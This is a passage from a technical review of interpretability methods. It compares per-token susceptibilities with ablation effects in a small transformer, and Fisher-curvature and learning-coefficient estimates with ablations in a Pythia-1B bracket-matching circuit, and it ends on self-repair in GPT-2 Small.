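The most direct evidence that the second component has something to do with how the circuit forms comes from the retraining experiment in *Patterning*, which has four steps:

1. Compute susceptibilities for enough training text to cover about 4,000 steps.
2. Give each token a score on the second component. Strongly negative scores indicate induction patterns.
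3. Multiply the loss on tokens that score below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Leave tokens that score above 0 unchanged and interpolate in between.
4. Train four new networks at each setting for about 20,000 steps, repeating the same text.

With a multiplier of 0, almost no induction heads formed. Multipliers of 2 and 4 made them form sooner and gave them higher prefix-matching scores. Networks with a multiplier of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. The previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. In the networks with a multiplier of 0, the second component's variance also didn't grow the way it does when the serpent thickens.

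Changing the data along the second component should not have had such a specific effect if that component were an artefact of the sampler. The susceptibilities for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat when the induction tokens had no weight, so the effect was not perfectly selective.

But the result is not very surprising either, because a network that gets no training signal from repeated sequences is unlikely to learn to continue them, however those sequences were selected. A useful control would remove the tokens that meet the text-based definition of an induction pattern, without computing susceptibilities. If that suppressed the circuit equally well, the susceptibilities would have added little to the choice of data. The experiment also measures the circuit by attention scores, so finding out how much the retrained networks' predictions depend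 on the extra induction heads would require ablating heads in those networks.

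## Token by token: susceptibilities against ablation deltas

Susceptibilities and ablations give much the same grouping of the small transformer's heads, but their results for individual tokens do not match. Baker and colleagues tested heads 0:0 and 1:2 on code from GitHub and on DM Mathematics, a collection of maths problems built from repeated templates. They plotted each head's susceptibility for each token in context against the change in loss after zero-ablating the head, and describe the correlation as negligible.

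If "expressed" and "suppressed" described how a head affects a prediction, the correlation should be clearly negative. A head that expresses a token has a negative susceptibility for that token, and ablating the head should raise the loss on it.

Baker and colleagues also show a passage of legal text coloured by the susceptibility of head 1:4, by its ablation delta, and by the network's original loss. Token pairs that have already occurred stand out with positive susceptibilities, but the other two colourings don't show this pattern. Taken literally, the susceptibilities mean that 1:4 suppresses repetition, so the network should predict repeated tokens better without it. Such heads exist, and the paper cites one that inhibits copying in GPT-2 Small, an older public model. But ablating 1:4 doesn't have this effect, and later heads can't be compensating for its loss because none of them reads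 its output.

This evidence covers only a few cases. Heads 0:0, 1:2 and 1:4 are all multigram heads, so there is no token-level result for the induction heads, whose function is much better understood. Baker and colleagues chose the legal passage because the induction pattern is particularly visible in it.

### New information or failed validation

Baker and colleagues include the low correlation as one of their sanity checks and conclude that the signal "is not redundant". In an earlier version of the paper, they add that the two methods, if both valid, must often lead to the same conclusions about the model, such as how its heads are grouped, even though the raw numbers differ.

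However, random numbers would also be uncorrelated with ablation deltas, so the check only supports their reading if there is separate evidence that the susceptibilities contain a signal. The recovery of the induction circuit is one piece of evidence. Another is that the same token can have quite different susceptibilities in different contexts. In scientific papers, the susceptibility of head 0:0 to the token "to" forms two clusters, positive where "to" is an ordinary English word and negative where it is part of a LaTeX command, such as the one for the arrow in "N → ∞". Sampling noise would not produce a split by meaning, though this split may be common to all heads.

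Even if there is a signal, its interpretation can be disputed. Baker and colleagues call per-token susceptibilities attribution scores, which suggests that the scores identify the tokens a head works on. Deleting the head is the obvious way to check this, but for the heads they tested, deletion did not confirm it.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a similar problem with attention weights. Researchers initially took these weights as evidence of what a prediction depends on, but in 2019 Jain and Wallace and, separately, Serrano and Smith reported that this was unreliable because attention patterns could change dramatically while the prediction stayed the same. The 2026 paper concludes that intervening on heads gives stronger evidence than visualisation or correlation. It doesn't cover susceptibilities, but a susceptibility is also a correlation,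 taken across sampled weights.

The sceptic has a strong objection to the words "expression" and "suppression", which imply a sign that the ablations don't confirm. The objection is weaker when applied to the claim that susceptibilities contain information about structure, because two measurements can reflect the same structure without agreeing on each token. For example, the gradient of a token's loss largely determines the effect of a mild ablation but drops out of the susceptibility.

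### A pattern that all heads share

The raw correlation is also a weak test, because all heads share the first principal component, which explains 95.34% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.14% in layer 1.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose a fraction $s$ of the variance in a head's column comes from the shared pattern, and the head's ablation deltas are unrelated to that pattern. If the rest of the column has a correlation of $\rho$ with the deltas, the whole column has a correlation of

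$$\rho\sqrt{1-s}.$$

For an average head, the square root is 0.22 in layer 0 and 0.09 in layer 1. So even if the part specific to head 1:2 matched its ablation deltas perfectly, the correlation in the plot would be only about −0.09. These percentages are for all the datasets together and may differ for GitHub or DM Mathematics alone. Still, the published result mainly shows that the ablation deltas do not follow the shared pattern, and it leaves open whether they follow what is specific to each head.

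The legal passage has the same problem. Repeated sequences have high scores on the first component, so they would probably stand out for many other heads too. But the layer-1 multigram heads seem to respond to repetition more than the rest. Baker and colleagues averaged susceptibilities by position in the text, using 160 texts from each of 13 datasets, and found that they rise fastest for heads 1:0 to 1:5, from about the tenth token onwards. Longer contexts contain more repeated pairs, so the rise fits their account of suppression, though they say that the full explanation is unclear. Averaging the same heads' ablation deltas by position would test this account. If these heads suppress repetition, deleting them should help more, or harm less, later in the text.

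Part of the shared pattern may come from the estimator, which combines averages from two sampling runs. With $D_i$ for the loss on token $i$ relative to the overall loss, the extra term that this adds to each head's own covariance is

$$\langle\phi_C\rangle_C\big(\langle D_i\rangle_{\text{all}} - \langle D_i\rangle_C\big).$$

Every head's column includes the average over all weights, $\langle D_i\rangle_{\text{all}}$, multiplied by $\langle\phi_C\rangle_C$. This multiplier is the head's estimated learning coefficient divided by $n\beta$, so the average is weighted more heavily for heads with higher coefficients.

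Suppose two heads have multipliers of 0.2 and 0.3. If a token's relative loss rises by 1 when all the weights move, this adds 0.2 to its entry in the first column and 0.3 to its entry in the second. If its relative loss falls by 0.5, the contributions are −0.1 and −0.15. If the columns contained nothing else, standardising would make them identical, and one principal component would explain all their variance.

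The extra term comes from the definition of the susceptibility, not from a coding error. Baker and colleagues define $\phi_C$ to be zero unless all the weights outside the component have their trained values, but they average it over a posterior in which those weights also vary. The average therefore depends on how much of the posterior's probability lies where those weights keep their trained values. Upweighting a token changes that amount, and the extra term measures the change. That change depends on how sensitive the token is to the rest of the network, which has little to do with the head being studied.

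This term's contribution to the first principal component is inferred from the algebra; Baker and colleagues do not report it. The heads' own covariances could also be similar, because the same tokens may be fragile whichever head changes. If removing the term made the columns less alike, it would also make the comparison with ablation more informative.

### Direct effects on the logits

Baker and colleagues also looked for a relation between susceptibilities and what a head adds directly to the logits. Inside a head, a short vector holds the information gathered from the attended positions, and they call its entries neurons. The head's output matrix $W_O$ maps this vector into the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps the result to logits. Each entry of $W_UW_O$ is therefore the amount that one neuron adds to one token's logit per unit of activity.

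They hypothesized that if a head has a negative susceptibility for a token, its neurons typically raise that token's logit. For each token in their sample, they averaged the head's susceptibility over all the contexts in which that token was the correct next token. They compared this average with the token's average entry in $W_UW_O$ across the head's neurons. The relation was very weak for every head, and the slopes did not have a consistent sign, so they rejected the hypothesis.

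However, this test was very unlikely to succeed, because the sign of a neuron in an attention head is arbitrary. Flipping the sign of all the weights that compute a neuron and all the weights applied to it leaves the head's output unchanged on every text, but it also flips the sign of the neuron's entries in $W_UW_O$, which changes the average over neurons. Doing this to every neuron in a head reverses the slope of the comparison without changing the network's predictions. The average would make more sense for neurons in an MLP, because their activation function largely fixes their sign.

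A better test would use the neurons' actual values on a text. Multiplying them by $W_UW_O$ gives the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token in that context, and flipping a neuron's sign leaves this contribution unchanged. One could compare it with the susceptibility for the same token in the same context. For layer-0 heads, this would still miss whatever they contribute through later heads, so it would be fairer to start with the layer-1 heads.

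### Comparing the two matrices

The four plots use only a small part of the available data. An ablation matrix with the same rows and columns as the response matrix would allow a comparison of all sixteen heads at once. It is also cheap to compute:

1. Run the network on the tokens in the response matrix and save the loss on each.
2. Ablate one head, run the network again on the same texts, and subtract the first set of losses from the second.
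3. Repeat for the other fifteen heads, with one column for each.
4. Standardise the columns as in the response matrix, and reverse the sign of the susceptibilities so that a high value in either matrix should mean that the head helps.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses per-token losses of this kind and describes two ways to ablate a head. A full ablation removes everything the head contributes, while a pattern-preserving ablation removes its contribution to the output of later heads but leaves their attention patterns unchanged. The two are the same in layer 1 of this network, but the choice matters in layer 0 because a previous-token head contributes to induction by helping the induction head attend to the right position. A pattern-preserving ablation would leave that effect intact, so the matrix needs full ablations.

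A search of the literature found no published comparison of the two full matrices. There are at least four ways to make one.

The simplest comparison is to correlate each head's susceptibilities with its ablation deltas, using ranks as well as raw values, since a few very large deltas can dominate an ordinary correlation. A useful control is to correlate the head's susceptibilities with the ablation deltas of the other fifteen heads. If the susceptibilities of head 1:2 correlate no better with its own deltas than with those of head 1:0, the agreement is not specific to head 1:2.

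The overlap between top tokens measures agreement where the head matters most, and researchers usually look at these tokens when they name a head. It is the number of tokens that appear in both the 1,000 with the largest ablation deltas and the 1,000 most strongly expressed according to the susceptibilities. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, two unrelated lists of this size would share about 50.

One can compare the matrices as wholes by measuring the angles between the subspaces spanned by their leading principal components. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of these angles. One should do this separately for the loadings on heads and the scores on tokens. With only eight heads in a layer, two random three-dimensional subspaces have an average squared cosine of 3/8, so moderately small angles between the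 head subspaces are weak evidence of agreement. With thousands of tokens, that average is close to zero.

The last option is to cluster the tokens by their rows in each matrix separately and compare the two clusterings. The adjusted Rand index counts the pairs of tokens that both clusterings put in the same cluster and corrects for chance. It is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones.

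These comparisons can give opposite answers, as in this invented example with four heads, P to S:

| Token | Ablation delta, P and Q | Ablation delta, R and S | Susceptibility, P and Q | Susceptibility, R and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |

For every head, the correlation between susceptibility and ablation delta is exactly zero. Yet both matrices group head P with Q and R with S, so the adjusted Rand index for the heads is 1, and the angle between their leading head loadings is 0°. The token groupings differ, since token 1 is grouped with token 2 by ablation but with token 3 by susceptibility. The adjusted Rand index for the tokens is −0.5, and the leading token scores are at right angles.

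The small transformer could be a case like this, so agreement about which heads belong to the induction circuit doesn't confirm what the susceptibilities suggest about which tokens those heads help predict.

### Zero ablation, noise and common tokens

The evidence for agreement and for disagreement comes from different kinds of ablation. Wang and colleagues labelled the heads by mean ablation, looking only at the 1,000 most affected tokens. Baker and colleagues used zero ablation and correlated over all the sampled tokens. Zero ablation also removes the constant part of a head's output, which can change the loss on many tokens unrelated to the head's function. The earlier finding that the choice of ablation makes little difference was about averages over a dataset, and the choice may matter much more for individual tokens. Repeating the four plots with mean ablation would quickly settle whether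 the kind of ablation explains the disagreement.

Sampling noise is harder to assess. The per-token estimates use four chains of 100 draws, and successive draws are correlated, so each value rests on fewer than 400 independent samples. Baker and colleagues checked that per-token values average to the susceptibility of the whole dataset, but averaging over many thousands of tokens removes most of the noise in individual values. The same check gave a correlation of 0.817 and a slope of 16.0 in an earlier version of the paper, compared with 0.958 and 9.8 in the later version (the expected slope is 10), so the estimates changed considerably between versions.

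The high similarity between heads doesn't rule out noise either. Noise from each head's own sampling run can account for at most the small part of the variance that the heads don't share, but that is the part that should match the head's ablation deltas. Noise in $\langle D_i\rangle_{\text{all}}$ enters every column, so it looks like a shared pattern.

One can measure the noise by splitting the chains into two pairs, computing the susceptibilities from each pair, removing the shared component and correlating the results. If this correlation is 0.5, then by a standard formula the reliability of all four chains together is $2\times0.5/(1+0.5)$, or about 0.67. A true correlation of −0.6 with the ablation deltas would then appear as $-0.6\times\sqrt{0.67}$, or about −0.49. If the results from the two pairs were uncorrelated, the susceptibilities would be too noisy to compare with the ablation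 deltas.

The mix of tokens in the text also affects the correlation. In a sample of 163,000 tokens of GitHub code, about 43,000 are single spaces. The space token's average susceptibility for head 0:0 is −1.49, with a standard deviation of 0.52. A correlation over all GitHub tokens therefore depends heavily on how ablating 0:0 changes the prediction of spaces. Computing the correlation separately for each common token would avoid this, and "to" would be a good first choice. If ablating 0:0 also affects "to" differently in prose and in LaTeX, the two methods agree on a distinction that the overall correlation could easily hide.

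### Experiments that could separate the two readings

Ablation deltas might disagree with susceptibilities only because they include the gradient of the token's loss. To remove most of the gradient's effect, one can measure how each token's loss changes when the head's output is reduced by 10% and when it is increased by 10%, then average the two changes. The gradient contributes equal and opposite amounts to each, so the average mainly reflects the curvature of the token's loss.

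The one-weight head from earlier shows the effect, this time with a full deletion and a doubling instead of the 10% changes. Deleting the head raises the loss by 1.5 on token A and 0.5 on token B. Doubling its weight changes the losses by −0.5 and 2.5. Averaging the two changes for each token gives 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so B now ranks first, as it does by susceptibility. The match is probably weaker in a real head, because scaling the output tests only one of many directions in which the weights can move.

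This experiment is worth running only after removing the shared pattern and confirming that the chains agree with one another. If the susceptibilities then match the two-sided average but not the ordinary ablation deltas, Baker and colleagues are right that the signal is new, but "expression" is a misleading name for it. If the chains disagree, the sceptic is right that the token-level values for single heads are unvalidated, although patterns across many tokens could still be real.

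A signal that repeats across chains but matches neither kind of ablation would need a separate test. One could find the tokens on which the two methods disagree most about a head, give those tokens more weight in further training, and measure whether that head changes more than the others. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 should be in all of these tests. Ablating 1:6 harms the prediction of repeated sequences, yet its susceptibility to them shifts towards what Baker and colleagues call suppression, so the two methods may disagree in sign for this head.

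## A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues extended the comparison from the small transformer to Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP. They describe this as the first test of whether the two accounts agree in a pretrained language model. Other researchers had already estimated learning coefficients in Pythia models, but they had no independent account of what the components did.

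For each whole component, Ji and colleagues compare how tightly its weights are constrained with how much the model's predictions change when they ablate it. They do not compute susceptibilities.

### Predicting a closing bracket

The model's task is to continue strings of correctly nested brackets. After `( [ ( )`, for example, the next closing bracket has to be `]`. A simple algorithm solves the task by putting each opening bracket on top of a stack and removing the top one at each closing bracket. The bracket left on top determines which closing bracket can come next. Because the algorithm is known, researchers can calculate every intermediate quantity, such as the nesting depth, and check whether the network computes it too.

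The main measurements use 128 strings with four types of bracket and cover the 5,475 positions where the next token is a closing bracket. Pythia-1B's top prediction is correct at 59.5% of them. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal as well. It ranks the correct closing bracket above the other three at 86% of positions.

### Twenty-six components in five stages

Ji and colleagues identified the circuit by standard methods, without using any measure of the weights' geometry. They zero-ablated each of the 144 components. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time, until the logit gap between the correct closing bracket and an incorrect one was back to 80% of its normal size. Attention patterns, path patching and probes (linear maps that read a quantity from the residual stream) then helped to assign roles:

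| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 0; heads 0:0 to 0:7 | Encode the current token |
| 2 | MLPs 1 to 5; heads 1:1, 2:1, 2:5 | Update the stack |
| 3 | Heads 7:2, 7:4, 7:5, 9:4, 14:1 | Read which type of bracket to close |
| 4 | MLP 11 | Turn the type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | MLPs 13 to 15 | Adjust the final prediction |

Probes alone would be poor evidence for these roles, because a probe can decode the nesting depth quite accurately even from the untrained model, which cannot do the task.

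The best evidence comes from removing information from the model as it processes new strings. Ji and colleagues fitted a 24-dimensional subspace that encodes which bracket type occupies each position in the stack. Removing this subspace from the outputs of the eight stage 2 components lowered accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. In a separate test, they removed the three dimensions that distinguish the closing brackets from one another from 15 mostly later components, and accuracy fell to 39.3%.

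The evidence that the account is complete is weaker. Restricting the outputs of 24 of the model's components to directions that encode the token, the stack, the position or the answer preserves 76.3% of the logit gap, while a similar number of directions from principal component analysis, chosen without reference to brackets, preserves 90.3%. It is also unclear which heads belong to the circuit. An appendix lists eleven heads that read the bracket type, but only four of them are among the 26 components. Some of the 118 "other" components therefore also take part in the task, which makes any contrast between them and the circuit less clear.

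MLPs 13 to 15 work against the correct answer on average. Removing the answer directions from any one of them raises accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Ji and colleagues avoid this complication by measuring ablation effects with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ignores their sign. Their comparison therefore cannot test whether the two methods agree on signs. Disagreement on signs was the main problem with susceptibilities in the small transformer.

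### Three ways to measure curvature

Ji and colleagues use the same divergence to measure the effect of changing weights. They displace one component's weights by $u$ and define $K(u)$ as the average divergence from the trained model's predictions. They measure displacements relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, so a displacement of 0.1 moves a typical weight by a tenth of its size. Close to the trained weights, $K$ rises quadratically in every direction, and its curvatures $\kappa_1, \kappa_2, \dots$ along the principal directions are the eigenvalues of the component's Fisher matrix.

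The Fisher trace adds up all the curvatures:

$$A = \tfrac12\sum_i \kappa_i.$$

If each weight moves randomly with a standard deviation of $r$, the predictions diverge by about $r^2A$ on average.

The large-temperature count measures how many directions are constrained, rather than how steep they are in total:

$$C_t = \frac12\sum_i \frac{t\kappa_i}{1+t\kappa_i}, \qquad t = \frac{n\beta}{\gamma}.$$

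This is the learning coefficient estimate for a quadratic loss, added up over all directions. Only directions with a curvature well above $1/t$ count almost in full, as one half each. For the count, $t$ is one million. (The name is misleading, since $n\beta$ is an inverse temperature.)

The gain Fisher measures the curvature in a single direction. If one multiplies the component's output by $1+g$, it is

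$$G = \frac{\partial^2 K}{\partial g^2}\Big|_{g=0},$$

so a small $g$ changes the predictions by about $\tfrac12 G g^2$. Scaling the output is equivalent to scaling the component's output weights, so this is one direction among the roughly 2.1 million in which a head's weights can move.

An invented example shows how the Fisher trace and the count differ. Suppose a component has a curvature of 0.001 in each of 100 directions and none in the others. Its Fisher trace is 0.05 and its count is about 50. If the curvature in all 100 directions quadruples, the trace rises to 0.2 but the count stays at about 50. If the component instead gains another 300 directions with a curvature of 0.001, the trace also rises to 0.2, and the count rises to about 200.

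### Draws that preserve the predictions

These formulas assume that displacements are small enough for the loss to be nearly quadratic. Ji and colleagues therefore set limits on each draw in advance. The predictions may diverge by at most 0.02, the loss may change by at most 0.1, accuracy may change by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix may move by more than half its typical size. A draw must also meet these conditions at half and a quarter of its displacement.

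They tested 128 random directions for each of the 26 circuit components and seven others, with both signs and at several distances. When weights moved by about 2.5% of their typical size, virtually every draw met the conditions. At 20%, all the draws met them for only about half of the combinations of component and checkpoint. At 2.5%, the average divergence typically differed from the quadratic prediction by 0.04%.

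The quadratic approximation is so good that they could calculate the count from the curvatures without sampling. They estimated the distribution of curvatures for all 144 components at all 154 public checkpoints, a total of 22,176 combinations. They used six checkpoints to choose settings and the other 148 for the statistics.

In the region where predictions are preserved, the non-quadratic part was typically only 0.03% of the estimate at $t = 10^4$. This result is somewhat awkward for singular learning theory, which is supposed to capture more than ordinary curvature.

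The count also never levels off. It grows about fourfold for each tenfold increase in $t$ up to a million, and faster after that. If the data constrained a definite set of directions and left the rest free, the count would stop rising at large enough $t$. Because it doesn't, the number of constrained directions depends on where one sets the threshold. An online essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, makes a related theoretical objection, that the theory's approximations can be far off in high-dimensional networks with finite data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found that settings also matter outside Pythia-1B. It varied only the sampler's settings for one trained model, and the estimated coefficient changed steadily with the logarithm of $\gamma$.

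### Ranking components at the end of training

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated each component's learning coefficient with a Metropolis sampler, which accepts or rejects each proposed move so that the draws follow the intended distribution. Across the 144 components, the estimates had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.64 with the effects of both zero ablation and mean ablation. Part of this correlation could come from the difference between MLPs and heads, since MLPs have far more weights and generally higher estimates. But the correlation is still 0.51 among the heads alone and 0.80 among the 16 MLPs.

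The 0.64 is a result about curvature. The sampler's settings correspond to $t = 10$, where hardly any direction counts in full, and the estimates have a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace. Head 14:1 has a trace of 0.050, so its estimate should be about 0.5, which is not a count of the constrained directions among its 2.1 million. The estimates in Pythia-1B behave like a sum of curvatures, which was only a possibility for the small transformer.

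The correlation also depends on the units used to measure changes in the weights. It rose from 0.64 to 0.86 when Ji and colleagues moved all weights by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to their typical size. They also changed the overall size of the displacements, so the effect of the units alone is uncertain. Unlike the true learning coefficient, these estimates depend on the choice of units.

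On natural text that contains brackets, the correlation falls to 0.16, and among the heads it is slightly negative (−0.18). Ji and colleagues note that they did not identify the circuit on such text, but neither ranking requires one, because both cover all 144 components and use the same natural inputs. The lack of an identified circuit therefore does not explain the low correlation. Removing the stack directions lowers accuracy on natural text too, from 83.6% to 58.2%.

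Reducing each component's output by only 1% still gave a correlation of just 0.19 on natural text, so the size of the ablations doesn't explain the low correlation either. The effect of moving the output in the ablation's direction is a poor guide here to the average effect over all directions. The correlation again depends on the units, and is 0.56 with equal absolute displacements. The natural-text sample has only 177 scored positions. More text would show whether the low correlation is stable, but there would still be no obvious reason to prefer one choice of units to the other.

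### Changes during training

The other part of the comparison is whether a component's curvature and its ablation effect change at the same time. For each component, Ji and colleagues took the change in each measure from one checkpoint to the next. They removed what one could predict from the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, then calculated the rank correlation of what remained. The table gives the median over components:

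| Measure | Own ablation, all 144 | Own ablation, 26 circuit components | Own ablation, 118 others | Median ablation of all components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

The correlation for the Fisher trace is positive for 97% of components, and it is about the same on a second, independently generated set of strings. The levels of the two measures correlate much less strongly than their changes do, with a median correlation of 0.15 after the same adjustments.

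Most of the agreement seems to come from a model-wide trend. A component's Fisher trace correlates almost as strongly with the median ablation effect across the model (0.50) as with the effect of ablating that component (0.51). This comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because a median over 144 components is less noisy than a single component's series. Pairing each trace with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random gives a correlation of 0.26. The trace therefore contains some information about its own component, but a researcher who sees it jump should first suspect a change in the whole model.

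One reason for the shared trend is that a component's Fisher trace depends on the rest of the network. Both the trace and the effect of an ablation increase if later layers become more sensitive to the component's output. To measure this dependence, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. On average, later layers and the rest of the network accounted for 44% of the change in a component's trace, earlier layers for 35%, and its own weights for 21%. When the traces rose late in training, the components' own weights were typically pushing them down. These shares are approximate, because combining two checkpoints produces a mismatched network.

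The weight-refined learning coefficient has the same limitation. It varies only one head's weights, but the loss it uses also depends on the rest of the model. A turn in a head's curve therefore does not prove that the head itself changed. This also applies to the small transformer, although ablations at different checkpoints gave independent evidence that some of its heads had changed roles.

The correlations also cover little of the period when the circuit first forms. On strings with two types of bracket, a probe for the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket improves from an $R^2$ of 0.03 to 0.56 in the first 2,000 steps, and reaches only 0.68 by step 143,000. Nearly all the checkpoints in the statistics come after step 2,000. Ji and colleagues set aside six checkpoints, including those at steps 512 and 2,000, and their analysis of pairs excludes any change that starts or ends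 at one of the six. If they did the same for single components, they used none of the changes between steps 256 and 3,000, and the 0.51 mostly reflects how an existing circuit fluctuates and reorganises.

### A very small ablation

Most of the gain Fisher's 0.97 correlation is built into its definition, so it is weaker evidence of agreement between the two families than it appears. Ablation reduces a component's output to zero ($g = -1$), while the gain Fisher measures the effect of small reductions toward zero. For a 5% reduction, the predicted divergence is $\tfrac12 \times 0.05^2 \times G$, or $0.00125\,G$, and Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 1.00 between this prediction and the measured effect.

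The result shows that the effects of small and complete ablations mostly change together during training, which wasn't guaranteed. The correlation is weaker for the circuit, at 0.80 compared with 0.98 for the other components, so a small ablation is a worse guide to a complete one for the components that researchers care most about.

Ji and colleagues see it as an advantage that the gain Fisher needs no replacement value, but in practice, scaling an output towards zero uses zero as the replacement. One could equally scale it towards its mean, which would give a different curvature.

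Once they control for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace has almost no relation to the ablation effect (0.07 for changes). The gain Fisher is already so close to the ablation effect that little is left for any other measure to explain, so the low value doesn't show that the trace contains no information about ablation.

### Why the count misses the circuit's growth

The count is the measure closest to the original idea of a learning coefficient, and it gives the weakest result for the circuit. Changes in the count correlate with ablation effects at 0.47 for the other components but only 0.09 for the circuit components. This difference appears both among heads and among MLPs.

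Ji and colleagues attribute this to circuit components growing by having a stronger effect along directions that the data already constrain. This raises the trace but not the count, as in the invented example where 100 directions became four times as steep. If this is right, the count could detect when a component acquires new structure but would miss one that only becomes more important.

The figures for the trace and the count are not directly comparable, however, because Ji and colleagues also controlled for the Fisher trace when they tested the count. The 0.09 therefore means that the count adds little beyond the trace for circuit components, and the raw correlation could be stronger. The threshold could also matter. At $t = 1{,}000$ instead of a million, the correlation is 0.08 for circuit components and only 0.12 for the others, so the contrast between the two groups largely disappears.

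### Pairs of components

Ablating two components together can have a different effect from the sum of the effects of ablating each separately. Ji and colleagues compared this difference with the interaction curvature, a measure of local geometry. This curvature is how much scaling one component changes the network's response to scaling the other, apart from any change that scaling either one alone could produce.

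Some interaction would occur even if the two components' contributions to the logits were additive, because the softmax is not linear. To remove it, they subtracted the result for a reference model whose logits are linear in the two scalings. They also built toy models to show that the Fisher matrix can fail to reflect the remaining interaction. All these models have the same matrix, but the interaction after a joint ablation is $\log\cosh\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the interaction curvature, which gives zero when $N=0$ and about 0.43 when $N=1$.

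In Pythia-1B the relation is much weaker. Over 43 pairs from the circuit, the median correlation across training was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new sets of strings, after controlling for the Fisher matrix, the loss and the training step. For 43 control pairs it was about 0.05. The consistency across strings suggests that the relation is real, but a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the ranks. The result also depends heavily on layer 0, because 28 of the 43 circuit pairs are pairs of layer-0 heads, which have partly redundant functions.

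All these results come from one model, and nearly all from one artificial task. A search found no published reply or replication, though the preprint is very recent. The closest independent work is probably *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which also starts from the weights and finds a mechanism for closing angle brackets in a language model. Ablating the parts of layer-1 attention that the mechanism uses lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. But the paper splits the weights into parts instead of measuring curvature, so its result doesn't test the correlations in Pythia-1B.

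### How far SGLD moves the weights

Most published learning coefficients come from SGLD. Ji and colleagues ran it with the standard software's settings on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints. The weights moved by several times their typical size, and every chain left the region where predictions are preserved.

This happens because each step adds noise with variance $\eta$ to every weight, so after $s$ steps a weight has moved by about $\sqrt{\eta s}$. With $\eta = 10^{-5}$ and 160 steps, that is 0.04, which is large compared with a typical weight in Pythia-1B. The pull back to the trained weights is too weak to prevent this movement over so few steps.

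In a single step the gradient is only a few thousandths as large as the noise, but it acts more consistently, so the chain fine-tunes the model on the test strings. The average loss therefore falls below that of the trained model, which makes nearly all the estimated coefficients negative. Raising $\gamma$ from 100 to about 700,000 would strengthen the pull toward the trained weights enough to keep the chain close to them, but the gradient would then have almost no influence and the chain would sample little more than random noise around those weights.

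A weak pull lets sampling move far enough from the trained weights to ruin the model's predictions. Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD on every component at every checkpoint with a far smaller $\gamma$. For the full model at the end of training, this raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56, about as bad as guessing uniformly from the whole vocabulary (10.83). If the loss after sampling is nearly this high at every checkpoint, the estimate, which is proportional to the rise in loss, goes up whenever the trained model's loss falls. A researcher could mistake this for the growth of new structure. The full model's estimates did have a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of its loss across training. From step 2,000 onwards, a constant post-sampling loss explains the estimates much less well, so they contain some other information, but not about the immediate neighbourhood of the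 trained weights.

Earlier estimates may not have the same problem. In the small transformer, the loss and the coefficient both fell during stage LM3. If sampling had simply destroyed the model, the coefficient would have risen as the loss fell. Sampling could still have damaged the model less severely. At the settings Wang and colleagues used for single heads, any estimate above 3 means that, on average, the sampled weights raise the loss by more than 0.1, the limit Ji and colleagues set for Pythia-1B.

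Other samplers may do better. Ji and colleagues tested only plain SGLD. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which they cite for estimates on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, uses a version that adapts its step sizes. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on deep linear networks, whose true learning coefficients can be calculated, and adaptive samplers gave the best estimates. Those networks have up to about 100 million parameters but are much simpler than transformers.

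It would be easy to find out how far the chains moved from the small transformer's trained weights. Wang and colleagues used $\gamma = 200$, and at equilibrium the pull toward those weights would by itself limit each weight's spread to about $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.07. One could compare that spread with the typical size of the model's weights, and measure how far the predictions diverge from the trained model's by the end of each chain. These checks would show whether the heads' coefficients describe the trained network or a badly damaged one.

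## Redundant heads and self-repair

Most of the ablations described so far remove one head at a time. This can understate a head's role, because the prediction barely changes if the rest of the network compensates. GPT-2 Small does this when it completes sentences such as "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul passed the salt to", where the answer is "Anna", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes name-mover heads that copy this name to the output. Backup name-mover heads normally don't copy it, but they start to when researchers remove the regular name movers. The ablation's effect on the prediction is therefore smaller than the name movers' contribution in the intact network.

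In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) similarly found that when they ablated a whole attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours networks with redundant parts.

### The size of self-repair

Some of what a head writes to the residual stream raises the logit of the correct token without passing through any later component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this the head's direct effect (DE). If nothing else in the network responded to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect does. They define self-repair as the difference between the two:

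$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and resample ablation brings its direct effect to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

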